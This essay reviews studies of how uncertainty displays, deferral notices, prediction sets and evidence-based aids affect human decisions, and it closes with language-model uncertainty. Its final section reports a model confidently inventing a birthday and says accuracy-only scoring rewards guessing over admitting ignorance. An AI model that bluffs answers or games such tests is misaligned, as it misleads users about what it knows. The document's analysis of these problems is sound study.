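Lee and Tok tested their distance-based score with health workers and students, who rated how well stroke patients performed an exercise, raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. The rating covers how close the hand gets to its target and whether the patient makes up for weakness with other movements, such as leaning back. A neural network trained on 15 patients and 10 healthy volunteers gives the same kind of rating from the positions of the person's joints on video.

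The analysis covers 27 participants. Nine were therapists with more than a year of experience in stroke rehabilitation, and the other 18 were students or health workers with little or no such experience. Each participant rated 14 cases with each of two displays, and the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 10 and wrong on 4.

Both displays showed the video, the AI's rating and the three features that most influenced that rating. One display added the network's ordinary class probability as a number, while the other added the distance-based score and a map of the most similar training cases. Participants could click on a case to see images of that patient, or point at it to see how well the AI had rated that patient and how far therapists had agreed.

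Participants made the right decision 74.3% of the time with the distance-based score and the map, and 66.1% of the time with the numerical score. The table converts the published percentages into counts out of 378 decisions per display.

| Decision | Numerical score | Distance-based score and similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 214 | 238 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 36 | 43 |
| Followed wrong advice | 49 | 53 |
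| Rejected right advice | 79 | 44 |
| All right decisions | 250 | 281 |

Of the 31 additional correct decisions, 24 came from following correct advice. The increase in rejected wrong advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and participants followed wrong advice slightly more often. The new display therefore seems to have reduced under-reliance, but there is little sign that it helped people catch the AI's errors.

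### How much of the gain came from the display

Before they saw the AI's output, participants were right on 71% of the cases in the new display condition and 67% of those in the numerical score condition. Their accuracy then rose by 3 points with the new display and fell by 1 point with the numerical score, so the displays can account for about 4 points of the original 8-point difference.

Therapists were less accurate with the AI than without it, falling from 80% to 77% with the new display and from 71% to 69% with the numerical score. They finished higher with the new display only because they started higher. With only nine therapists, a drop of 3 points is about four decisions, so this is weak evidence that the AI harmed them, but it is no evidence that the new display helped. The other participants improved from 66% to 72% with the new display. This pattern makes sense if the display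 mainly encourages people to follow the AI. The AI was right on 10 of 14 cases (71%), so following it can help someone who is right 66% of the time, but a person who is right 80% of the time can gain only by telling its good advice from its bad advice.

Lee and Tok describe the 3-point rise as complementary performance, which also requires people to do better than the AI alone. The AI was designed to be right in 270 of the 378 decisions, so the 281 that people got right with the new display would be slightly better than copying it every time. But the rows of the table imply that the AI was right in 282 decisions with the new display and 293 with the numerical score. The table may have no row for people who rejected a wrong rating and then chose another wrong one, which could explain the difference. Either way, people with the new display did about as well as the AI would have done alone.

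The published figures on changed decisions are also puzzling. With the numerical score, participants reportedly changed 33% of their decisions to right ones and 20% to wrong ones. Accuracy should then have risen by at least 13 points, but it fell by 1. According to the paper's abstract, the new display also reduced changes to wrong decisions by 7 points, but that figure applies only to participants who had first explored different confidence thresholds for handing cases to the AI. Among all participants, the drop was 2 points and not statistically significant.

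Even the remaining 4 points can't be credited to the explanation, because the new display gave participants a different, distance-based score as well as the similar cases. A third condition with only the distance-based score would have separated the two effects. More participants preferred the numerical display (11) than the new one (9), and some said the number was faster and easier to read.

### Why the distance-based score can't identify a novel case

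The score starts from the distance d_k between a new case and the centre of each class k. Lee and Tok divide it by the largest distance they observed, d_max, and compute

c_k = e^(1 − d_k/d_max) / [e^(1 − d_1/d_max) + … + e^(1 − d_K/d_max)].

The score depends only on the differences between the distances, because adding the same amount to every distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor.

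Suppose two classes have centres 4 units apart, and d_max is 10. A case halfway between the centres is 2 units from each and scores 50%. A case 9 units from both centres also scores 50%. The score doesn't distinguish the first case, which is ambiguous if both classes are common there, from the second, which may well be novel. Confident answers have the same problem. A case at the centre of one class is 0 units from it and 4 from the other, and scores 60%. A case 5 units further out on the same line is 5 and 9 units from the centres, and also scores 60%.

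The map of similar cases may not make up for this, because a patient who is far from everyone else may not look far away on it. Lee and Tok drew the map with t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together but can badly distort larger distances, although the images of the supposedly similar patients might still show the difference. They did not test whether the map or the images would reveal such a patient, because all their cases came from the same group of stroke patients that supplied most of the training data.

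Lee and Tok chose the distance-based score because it identified uncertain cases better than four others. At each threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, they replaced the AI's rating with a therapist's wherever the score was below the threshold, then computed an F1 score for the combined ratings. On the patients' data, the average F1 score over all thresholds was 91.8% for the distance-based score, 85.3% for the ordinary class probability and 78.8% for dropout sampling.

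This procedure favours any score that never gets very high. If there are three possible ratings, as the map's three colours suggest, the distance-based score can't exceed e/(e + 2), or 58%. The therapist therefore rates every case at the nine thresholds from 0.60 upwards, and the result is 100%. At the seven thresholds from 0 to 0.30, the AI rates every case and the result is its usual 82.8%. At the five thresholds in between, if the score ranked cases at random, the therapist would rate about half of them on average, for a result of about 91%. The average over all 21 thresholds would then be about 92%, as high as the published figure. An ordinary class probability can come close to 100%, so it benefits much less from this procedure. In a fair comparison, the same share of cases would go to the therapist under each score.

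### Five experts and explanations of doubt about blood cells

Wang and colleagues surveyed five medical experts about egRUE, their method for dividing a prediction's uncertainty among its features. The experts looked at nine images of blood cells. For three, the AI's prediction was right and the uncertainty score was low. For the other six, the prediction was wrong, and the score was high for three and low for three.

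The experts first saw each image with the prediction and the uncertainty score, and stated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the explanation, which highlighted the parts of the cell that contributed most to the uncertainty. They reported whether it raised, lowered or did not change their confidence in the prediction.

The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, although they had seen the uncertainty scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. But half of the 30 responses concerned predictions with a misleadingly low uncertainty score, so an expert who agreed may have been using the score as intended. The survey also had no control group that saw the predictions without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped. Nor can the 12 responses show whether explanations help, because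 the experts had not yet seen them.

After seeing the explanations, the experts tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty. This is encouraging, but a second look at the image could have had the same effect. The high uncertainty score may also have had more influence once the experts had to reconsider. We can't tell whether the explanations caused the change, because no group reconsidered its answers without them.

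The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In 4 of 15 responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction. In all four, the expert said the explanation matched what they had been unsure about themselves. Accurately explaining where the doubt lies can evidently make a system seem more competent, and people may then trust its answer more.

The survey measured the experts' stated confidence and did not require them to classify the cell again. It suggests that explanations of doubt affect experts' confidence in a prediction, sometimes in the wrong direction. It does not establish whether the explanations change experts' answers, since someone can become less confident and still choose the same answer.

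### Similar heartbeats instead of highlighted features

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested similar cases as explanations with 11 physicians and three medical students. Participants judged whether single heartbeats on an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) were normal or showed one of three irregularities. One display gave the AI's prediction, its probability, and highlights on the parts of the curve that mattered most. Another showed the 50 most similar heartbeats in the training data, with a chart of how many belonged to each class. Participants could overlay these heartbeats to see how much they varied. A third display also let participants stretch or flatten the curve and see how the AI's answer changed.

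Each display came with 12 heartbeats, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI.

| AI's prediction | Probability and highlights | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown the probability and highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 favoured the right answer at some point, then persuaded themselves that the AI's wrong answer was correct. One physician had started to call a heartbeat abnormal when she saw that the AI had classified it as normal. She then found some features consistent with a normal heartbeat and changed her mind.

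Participants could compare the new heartbeat with similar ones, which a probability of 60% would not have prompted them to do. In one case, the AI called a heartbeat normal because most of the similar ones were normal. A participant noticed that the normal ones had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, and that the new heartbeat lacked one. The similar heartbeats with a certain irregularity also lacked a P-wave, and the participant correctly chose that irregularity.

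This is the most promising result for similar cases, but it comes from a small think-aloud study that used different heartbeats for each display. The agreement rates for wrong predictions are based on 56 judgments per display and varied widely between participants. Lower agreement with wrong predictions also doesn't mean more correct answers, because participants who rejected a wrong prediction often wanted more information before deciding. The similar heartbeats replaced both the probability and the highlights, so the study can't show what they would add to a plain statement of uncertainty.

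Participants also failed to recognise gaps in the training data. One irregularity made up only 2.7% of the training heartbeats, so the AI often had too few good matches and filled the list with poor ones. Participants could see that these neighbours looked wrong, but didn't realise that the training data might contain few such heartbeats. They readily understood this when the researchers explained it afterwards. A system that shows similar cases should therefore probably display a message when it finds no close match.

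### Studies of understanding and trust

van der Waa and colleagues studied what people think of a confidence score based on similar past cases. They interviewed ship operators and described three ways of computing confidence. The operators understood the case-based method best and could reproduce its explanations most easily, but they preferred the ordinary class probability of a neural network. They considered confidence hard to estimate in their work, so they expected a good method to be complicated.

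Van der Waa and colleagues also surveyed 40 people online about a self-driving car that advises its driver when to switch on automatic mode. Participants preferred a general summary of the car's past experience to no explanation. They liked the explanation less when it also included a specific past case in which the car's advice had been wrong. The researchers suspect confirmation bias explains this, and they warn against leaving such cases out because people need them to judge how far to trust the advice. Neither study measured whether anyone made better decisions.

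*Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Le, 2023) summarises experiments on counterfactual explanations of confidence. These explanations show what would have to change for the AI to be more or less sure of the same answer. For example, if an AI predicts with 70% confidence that an employee will leave a company, the explanation could be that its confidence would have been 40% if the employee's daily rate had been 400 instead of 300. Some participants received the explanations as a set of examples, some received them as a graph, and some received no explanation.

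The experiments had 180 participants across two subject areas. The researchers measured understanding by asking participants which of several cases would get a higher confidence score from the AI, and measured trust with a questionnaire. Explaining with either examples or a graph increased understanding and trust compared with no explanation. People who saw examples tended to look for the closest one and overlook the overall trend, while people who saw a graph were unwilling to extend the trend beyond its last point.

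These experiments can show what the explanation itself adds because one group got no explanation. But they tested how well people could predict the AI's confidence, which is different from knowing when the AI is wrong. If the AI's confidence is high for a case far from the training data, someone who understands the score perfectly will correctly predict a misleading number. Greater trust also helps only when the advice is good. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), an early report of the experiments, leaves the effect on decisions to future studies.

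Lower confidence in one's own decision is just as hard to interpret. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users became less confident in their decisions when the display included the AI's uncertainty. Explanations of the advice made them more willing to act on it. The paper suggests that showing uncertainty alone may be counterproductive. However, lower confidence is harmful only if the decisions were good enough to justify more.

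### Advice split by data source

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured decisions directly. Its 240 participants each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs, technical details and an AI's advice. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the AI was correct for 75% of the cars.

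The AI assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. Half of the participants saw only the overall advice, and the other half also saw the two separate assessments. These showed where the AI's assessments conflicted, for example when it judged a price reasonable from the photographs but too high from the technical details. Some participants in each half also got short written explanations of the AI's reasoning, which made four groups of 60 people.

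| Display | Right decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate advice | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall advice with explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate advice with explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Mishra and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when a person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, which in this task is the same as making the right decision. The share of such decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. But people with the fullest display rejected wrong advice less often. They did better because they followed the AI more often, and it was right three times out of four. All four groups would have made more right decisions if they had always followed it.

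The 5-point rise combines the effects of the separate assessments and the explanations. On average, the explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.9 points, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.025). The separate assessments raised it by an average of 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Both made people follow more of the right advice, but the separate assessments also made them reject significantly less of the wrong advice. The explanations had no clear effect on how much wrong advice people rejected.

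Showing people the separate assessments changed their behaviour when the assessments agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. Seeing the agreement raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. People seem to have treated the two assessments as independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

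A drawback of this design is that conflict between the assessments did not make an error more likely, so participants had no reason to become more cautious when they saw it. In a system where conflict does predict errors, people might learn to use it, especially if they find out afterwards whether the advice was right. The experiment gave participants no such feedback.

The fullest display could be harmful for unusual cases. It made people follow about 9.6 percentage points more of the right advice than the plainest display did, but also 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, that adds 5.1 points to the share of right decisions (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4). If the AI were right about only 30% of a group of unusual cars and people responded in the same way, the share would fall by 3 points (0.3 × 9.6 − 0.7 × 8.4). The fullest display would lead to fewer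 right decisions whenever the AI was right less than about 47% of the time.

### Which comparisons isolate the explanation

The table sorts the studies by what differed between their conditions and what they measured.

| Study | What differed | Main outcome | Does it isolate the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Tok | Score and similar cases | Right decisions | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing, since everyone saw the score and then the explanation | Stated confidence | No |
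| Heartbeats | Similar cases replaced probability and highlights | Agreement with the AI | No |
| van der Waa and colleagues | Type of confidence score or explanation | Understanding and preference | No |
| Le | Counterfactual explanation or none | Understanding and trust | Yes, but not its effect on decisions |
| Mishra and colleagues | Explanation or none, with the same overall advice | Right decisions | Yes, but it explained the advice, not the doubt |

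None of these comparisons isolates the effect of explaining doubt on people's decisions. The used-car experiment comes closest. Its written explanations improved decisions slightly, but they supported the AI's answer, and the experiment had no uncertainty score to explain. Supporting an answer is an obvious way to increase agreement with it, whereas explaining doubt should help people reject wrong advice. So far, only the small heartbeat study shows any sign of this.

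*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers explanations of uncertainty in automated fact-checking and a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check an AI's verdicts. An experiment on explaining doubt in a decision aid that handles unusual cases would need to include cases unlike the training data and a group that gets no explanation. It would also need to count how often people accept right advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice.

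## What should people see when the system declines?

Developers must decide what a system shows when it declines a case. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 55% and declines the case. It could show the doctor nothing, or only a notice that it has declined. The notice could also state that the program rated pneumonia as more likely than not. Or the program could list the findings for and against each possible diagnosis without indicating which it rated most likely.

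The 55% gives the doctor some information to combine with her own. But it may also anchor her, keeping her judgment too close to the first answer she saw. Because the system declines the cases it predicts worst, its predictions for them are usually not very informative, but there is no obvious reason to expect weaker anchoring.

### Photographs from the Serengeti

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared the first three designs using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photographs contain no animal. An AI filters out the empty ones and declines about 1% of all photographs. The researchers asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 declined photographs contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions.

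| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures can be calculated from the averages in the paper. Overall, the notice raised accuracy by 3 points and the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly half of them, no better than chance. When the AI was right, showing its prediction without a notice raised people's accuracy from about 66% to 71%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from about 51% to 42%. The harm was larger than the benefit because the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for people. Only a third of people's unaided answers disagreed with the AI when it was right, but half did when it was wrong. Showing the prediction changed a similar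 share of the disagreeing answers in both cases (about 15% and 17%), so it made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

In the full test set, the AI was right about 57.7% of the photographs it declined. If people responded to those photographs in the same way, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8, and showing it would help only if the AI was right more than 63% of the time. So the result is a good reason to hide predictions that are close to guesses, but a weaker reason to hide those that are only doubtful.

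Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice helped because people concentrated harder on photographs they thought were difficult, but they did not measure how long people looked. The participants also didn't know that the AI had declined all 80 photographs. Since some carried a notice, the others may have seemed easy, and people may have looked at them less carefully. The condition without a message is therefore not quite the same as working without an AI. The researchers doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or for experts, although two Serengeti specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice.

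### Clinicians and "the model defers to you"

A deferral notice had a less welcome effect in a larger test with medical staff. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat them. An AI scored each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, so the system could withhold one score and show the others.

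Each clinician first treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had marked as harmful. The researchers had used the known diagnoses to identify these scores, about nine in ten of which were wrong, so the experiment tested a deferral rule far better than any real one. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its score.

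| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's score, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Notice of deferral | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the notice instead of the wrong scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The 7-point gap in accuracy between the notice and no AI was not statistically significant, but the 11-point rise in missed treatments was. This is a serious problem for simulations of deferral, which usually assume that people decide declined cases as they would without AI.

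Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Participants had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but they may not have kept this in mind. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. That could not happen with the Serengeti photographs, because participants had only one question to answer. A message such as "pneumonia not assessed" might be clearer, but the experiment tested only one wording.

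The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise in missed treatments. In an exploratory analysis, the rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in their practice and 2 points among those who had. Experience with the tools may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians.

### When a tentative prediction helps

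*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) found more benefit in showing people the machine's view. It describes a system that hands uncertain cases to people along with guidance from a large language model. In its pilot study, every participant was more accurate with the guidance than without it. On average, they were also more accurate than the model alone, and the guidance helped them reach the right answer even when the model was wrong. The results may differ because people in the Serengeti experiment saw only a label, which gave them nothing to check, but a pilot study is weak evidence for this explanation.

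In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing people the prediction in uncertain cases made almost no difference. Because the three results are mixed (one harmful, one neutral and one helpful), developers should probably hide the prediction by default and show it only after a test on declined cases finds that it helps.

A tentative prediction could also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure, by turning a doctor's "I don't know" into a guess. In a truly novel case, the best response may be to admit ignorance and ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could answer or decline each of six questions. Those who could consult an AI were less willing to decline, even when its advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

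A compromise is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the prediction. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and reports that such measures slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve decisions, and that participants liked them least.

### A set of possible answers

A prediction set narrows the options without choosing among them. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a randomised trial of such sets with 450 people, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). It used three tasks: naming an object in a briefly shown photograph, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. One group had no help from the model. Another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain.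 Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often.

People were more accurate with conformal sets than without help in all three tasks, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. They were also more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three, for example 59.1% compared with 55.4% on emotions. Conformal sets reliably saved time only in the task with names, and on emotions the people without help were fastest. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was right more often than people with any kind of help.

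The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. A system that can defer would normally answer those cases itself, so the trial is less encouraging for declined cases than its overall result suggests. The trial also drew all its test cases from the same population as the cases used to build the sets.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the photographs were out-of-distribution images, heavily altered with blur, frost or snow. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs that were hard for the model.

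| Display | Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Larger sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The smaller sets nearly doubled accuracy compared with no prediction, while the larger ones made no difference. Showing people the top answer, which was almost always wrong for these photographs, lowered accuracy in both columns, much as in the Serengeti experiment. Each column is based on only ten photographs, which may be why people without help did so much better in the second.

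On altered photographs that the model found easy, people did worse with sets (79.5%) than with the top answer (89.6%). Ideally, a system would show one answer for easy cases and a set for hard ones, but the researchers sorted the photographs into easy and hard using the correct labels, which a working system doesn't have. It could at least use the size of the set and withhold very large ones, which Zhang and colleagues suggest might be better than showing them.

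These results also depend on the right answer being in the set. The sets for the hard photographs contained it 90% of the time, even though the conformal guarantee does not cover altered images. The photographs were blurred or frosted, but they still showed things the model had learned to name. No set can include a disease that was missing from the training data. People may not look beyond the set, since 48% of the participants with sets took all their labels for altered photographs from them, while only 3% of those who saw a single answer used it for every altered photograph. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people did better when the software allowed them to choose only from the set, but that restriction could rule out the right answer in novel cases.

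The person can also go first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), an expert lists the plausible answers, and the AI then removes unlikely ones and adds any the expert may have missed. The developer sets two limits: how often the AI may drop the right answer when the expert listed it, and how often it may fail to add the right answer when the expert missed it. Suppose the expert's list contains the right answer 80% of the time, and the limits are 5% and 30%. The final set then contains it at least 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of the time. The expert thinks about the case before seeing any machine output, which should reduce anchoring. But Noorani and colleagues measured the quality of the final sets, not the quality of the decisions people would make with them. The basic guarantee also fails for cases from a new population. A second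 version adapts to such changes, but only if it is given the right answer after each case.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes that decision aids stop making recommendations. He compares two friends. Bluster always says what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Only three of more than 100 people at one of his talks preferred Bluster. He mainly argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, whereas experts usually think of several likely options and look for evidence that supports or refutes each. He recommends the approach, which he calls evaluative AI, for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore, and many declined cases fit this description.

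Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea by asking people to judge whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. For each feature x of the house and each possible answer h, the system computed the weight of evidence:

w = log [P(x given h)/P(x given not h)].

If 60% of cheap houses are old but only 20% of other houses are, age counts in favour of a low price, with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight counts against the answer. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

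People who saw the evidence for all three prices made better decisions than those who saw the prediction, and followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but their under-reliance increased slightly. Their written comments suggest that they paid more attention to the evidence and less to their own background knowledge. This can be a drawback in novel cases, where background knowledge may be all they have. Every group saw some machine output, so the experiment can't show that seeing evidence is better than seeing no output at all.

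People can still work out the recommendation from this display by adding up the evidence for each answer. If all answers are equally common in the training data, as they were here, the AI's prediction is the answer with the highest total weight.

The weights can be as misleading as an ordinary confidence score when a case is far from the training data. The system modelled numerical features as bell curves. With two classes centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, a case at 10 gets a weight of (10² − 8²)/2 = 18 for the second class, which the display would label decisive. This design, too, therefore needs a separate novelty check.

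### Advisers that stay silent

Some systems decline when their advice probably isn't worth the effort of considering it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert, who then spends time and effort resolving the contradiction. Their system therefore takes into account how likely the expert is to be right, how likely she is to accept the advice, and how much time and effort she would spend considering it.

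In a simplified version, the system should speak when

q × g > c,

where q is the chance that she accepts the advice, g is the expected benefit if she does, and c is the cost of considering it. Suppose an error costs 10, and the AI has a 70% chance of being right when it disagrees with a doctor about a yes-or-no question. Accepting the advice lowers her expected loss from 7 to 3. If she accepts such advice half the time, it is worth 2 on average, which justifies a cost of 1. If she accepts it only 20% of the time, it is worth 0.8 and the system should stay silent. In simulations based on data about human behaviour, advisers of this kind added more value than advisers that always spoke.

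However, this adviser may stay silent because the doctor is probably right, whereas a system with a novelty check stays silent because the case is too unlike its training data. A doctor who confuses the two could take silence on a novel case as reassurance, so the screen should state the reason.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how an AI's declining to give advice affects people's response to its later advice. They analysed eight financial decisions made by each of 455 people. For roughly half of them, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The others always got advice. Everyone got sound advice on the last two decisions.

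| Participants | Later advice accepted: AI always advised | Later advice accepted: AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the drop among the others was not reliable on its own. Among people who rated their expertise highly, the silences seem to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those who experienced silences accepted it more than 60% of the time throughout.

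These people also reported a lower mental burden when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). The researchers think this made them more receptive to the advice, but estimate that it accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in acceptance. Higher acceptance was good here only because the advice was always sound.

### The reviewer's workload and attention

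Deferral saves work, though perhaps less than developers expect. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would review about 1,000 Serengeti photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. The 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds for every photograph, but the researchers also estimate that an easy one takes only a second. If the easy photographs took one second each and the rest took ten, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours. The saving is still large, but the 1% of photographs left for people are the slowest to review.

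People also make more mistakes on the cases the system declines. Volunteers labelled about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly, whereas participants who saw declined ones without a message were right 58% of the time. The volunteers may have been more skilled, but a reviewer's overall accuracy is still a poor guide to her accuracy on hard cases. If the declined photographs had included the usual share that the AI gets right, these participants would have scored about 60%, barely above the AI's 57.7%.

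A queue of hard cases may also have a different mix of outcomes. About 30% of all the photographs contain an animal, but 46% of the declined ones do, so someone used to the ordinary mix might say "empty" too often. This is conjecture, as are most claims about the long-term effects of deferral based on these experiments. The measured effects concern how demanding the work feels, and they are mixed. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder with deferral notices than without AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale), while the self-rated financial experts found it a relief not to get advice on every case.

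Doctors who no longer see easy cases might lose their sense of what a normal patient looks like, but they might also get better at hard cases because they see more of them. The experiments with clinicians, animal photographs and financial decisions each took about half an hour or less, so they can't show whether skills fade over months.

Time pressure could make people more likely to follow a tentative prediction. In the Serengeti experiment, the prediction swayed about 12% of answers when people were unsure and 5% when they were confident. A hurried reviewer is likely to be unsure more often, but the researchers did not vary the time available.

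Deferral may also reduce scrutiny of the cases that the system does not flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the machine makes 32 errors on the 800 familiar ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor who checks everything would normally catch 16 of these errors, but catches only 8 once the system flags the 200 novel cases, because she assumes the rest are safe. The flags must then prevent more than 8 errors among the novel cases to reduce the total number of errors. The lower accuracy on Serengeti photographs without a notice could reflect this effect, but it could equally reflect extra effort on the flagged ones.

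A hospital could guard against several of these problems by mixing some ordinary cases with known outcomes into the queue without marking them. Reviewers would keep seeing normal patients, and the hospital would learn how often they are wrong on both ordinary and declined cases, but they would spend part of their time on cases the system could have handled.

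## Can language models tell people when a question is unlike their training data?

People ask language models for help with many kinds of decisions, including medical ones. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and its developers then train it further to answer questions. Making it uncertainty-aware would require checking how well that collection covers each new question.

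The amount of training text makes this hard. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of the few models whose developers publish all of their training data, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*), whereas the bone-age network learned from 12,612 X-rays. Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't look for gaps in it.

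Even with the full training text, it is unclear what counts as a similar case. A question can use a sentence that nobody has written before and still ask about a fact that appears in thousands of documents. An ordinarily worded question can also ask about a fact that is probably rare in the training text, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai co-wrote, describes asking an open-source model for that date, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

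Later training also changes how a model expresses doubt, regardless of what its training text covers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests scored by accuracy reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) shows the effect by rescoring old results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of them and wrong on 60.8%. Claude 3 Haiku declined most questions, so it was right on only 5.1% and wrong on 19.6%. GPT-4o ranks second of eight models by accuracy. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it drops to sixth, behind Haiku, and a program that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than all eight models.

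*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on one example is enough to change when a reasoning model declines to answer. An "I don't know" may therefore reflect later training as much as a gap in the original training data.

### Substitutes for a distance

Researchers have proposed several signals that a system could use instead of distance from the training data. Most of them predict errors without measuring how similar a question is to that data.

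| Signal | What it measures | Does it concern similarity to the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | How strongly the model favoured this wording | No |
| Probability of the question's tokens | How typical the question's wording is | Partly |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Whether the meaning changes between attempts | No |
| Stated confidence | What the model reports when asked | No |
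| Internal signals | Patterns in the network linked to knowing or declining | Indirectly at best |
| Search of the training text | How often phrases or names occur there | Yes, for wording and names |

A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces. For an answer with n tokens, a common score is the average of their logarithms:

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_n)/n.

An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an average log-probability of −0.51, the same as an answer whose two tokens are both at 0.6. The same calculation on the question's tokens measures how typical the question is. This is closer to measuring similarity to the training data, but it has the same problems as density models for images, and the birthday question would probably score as very typical.

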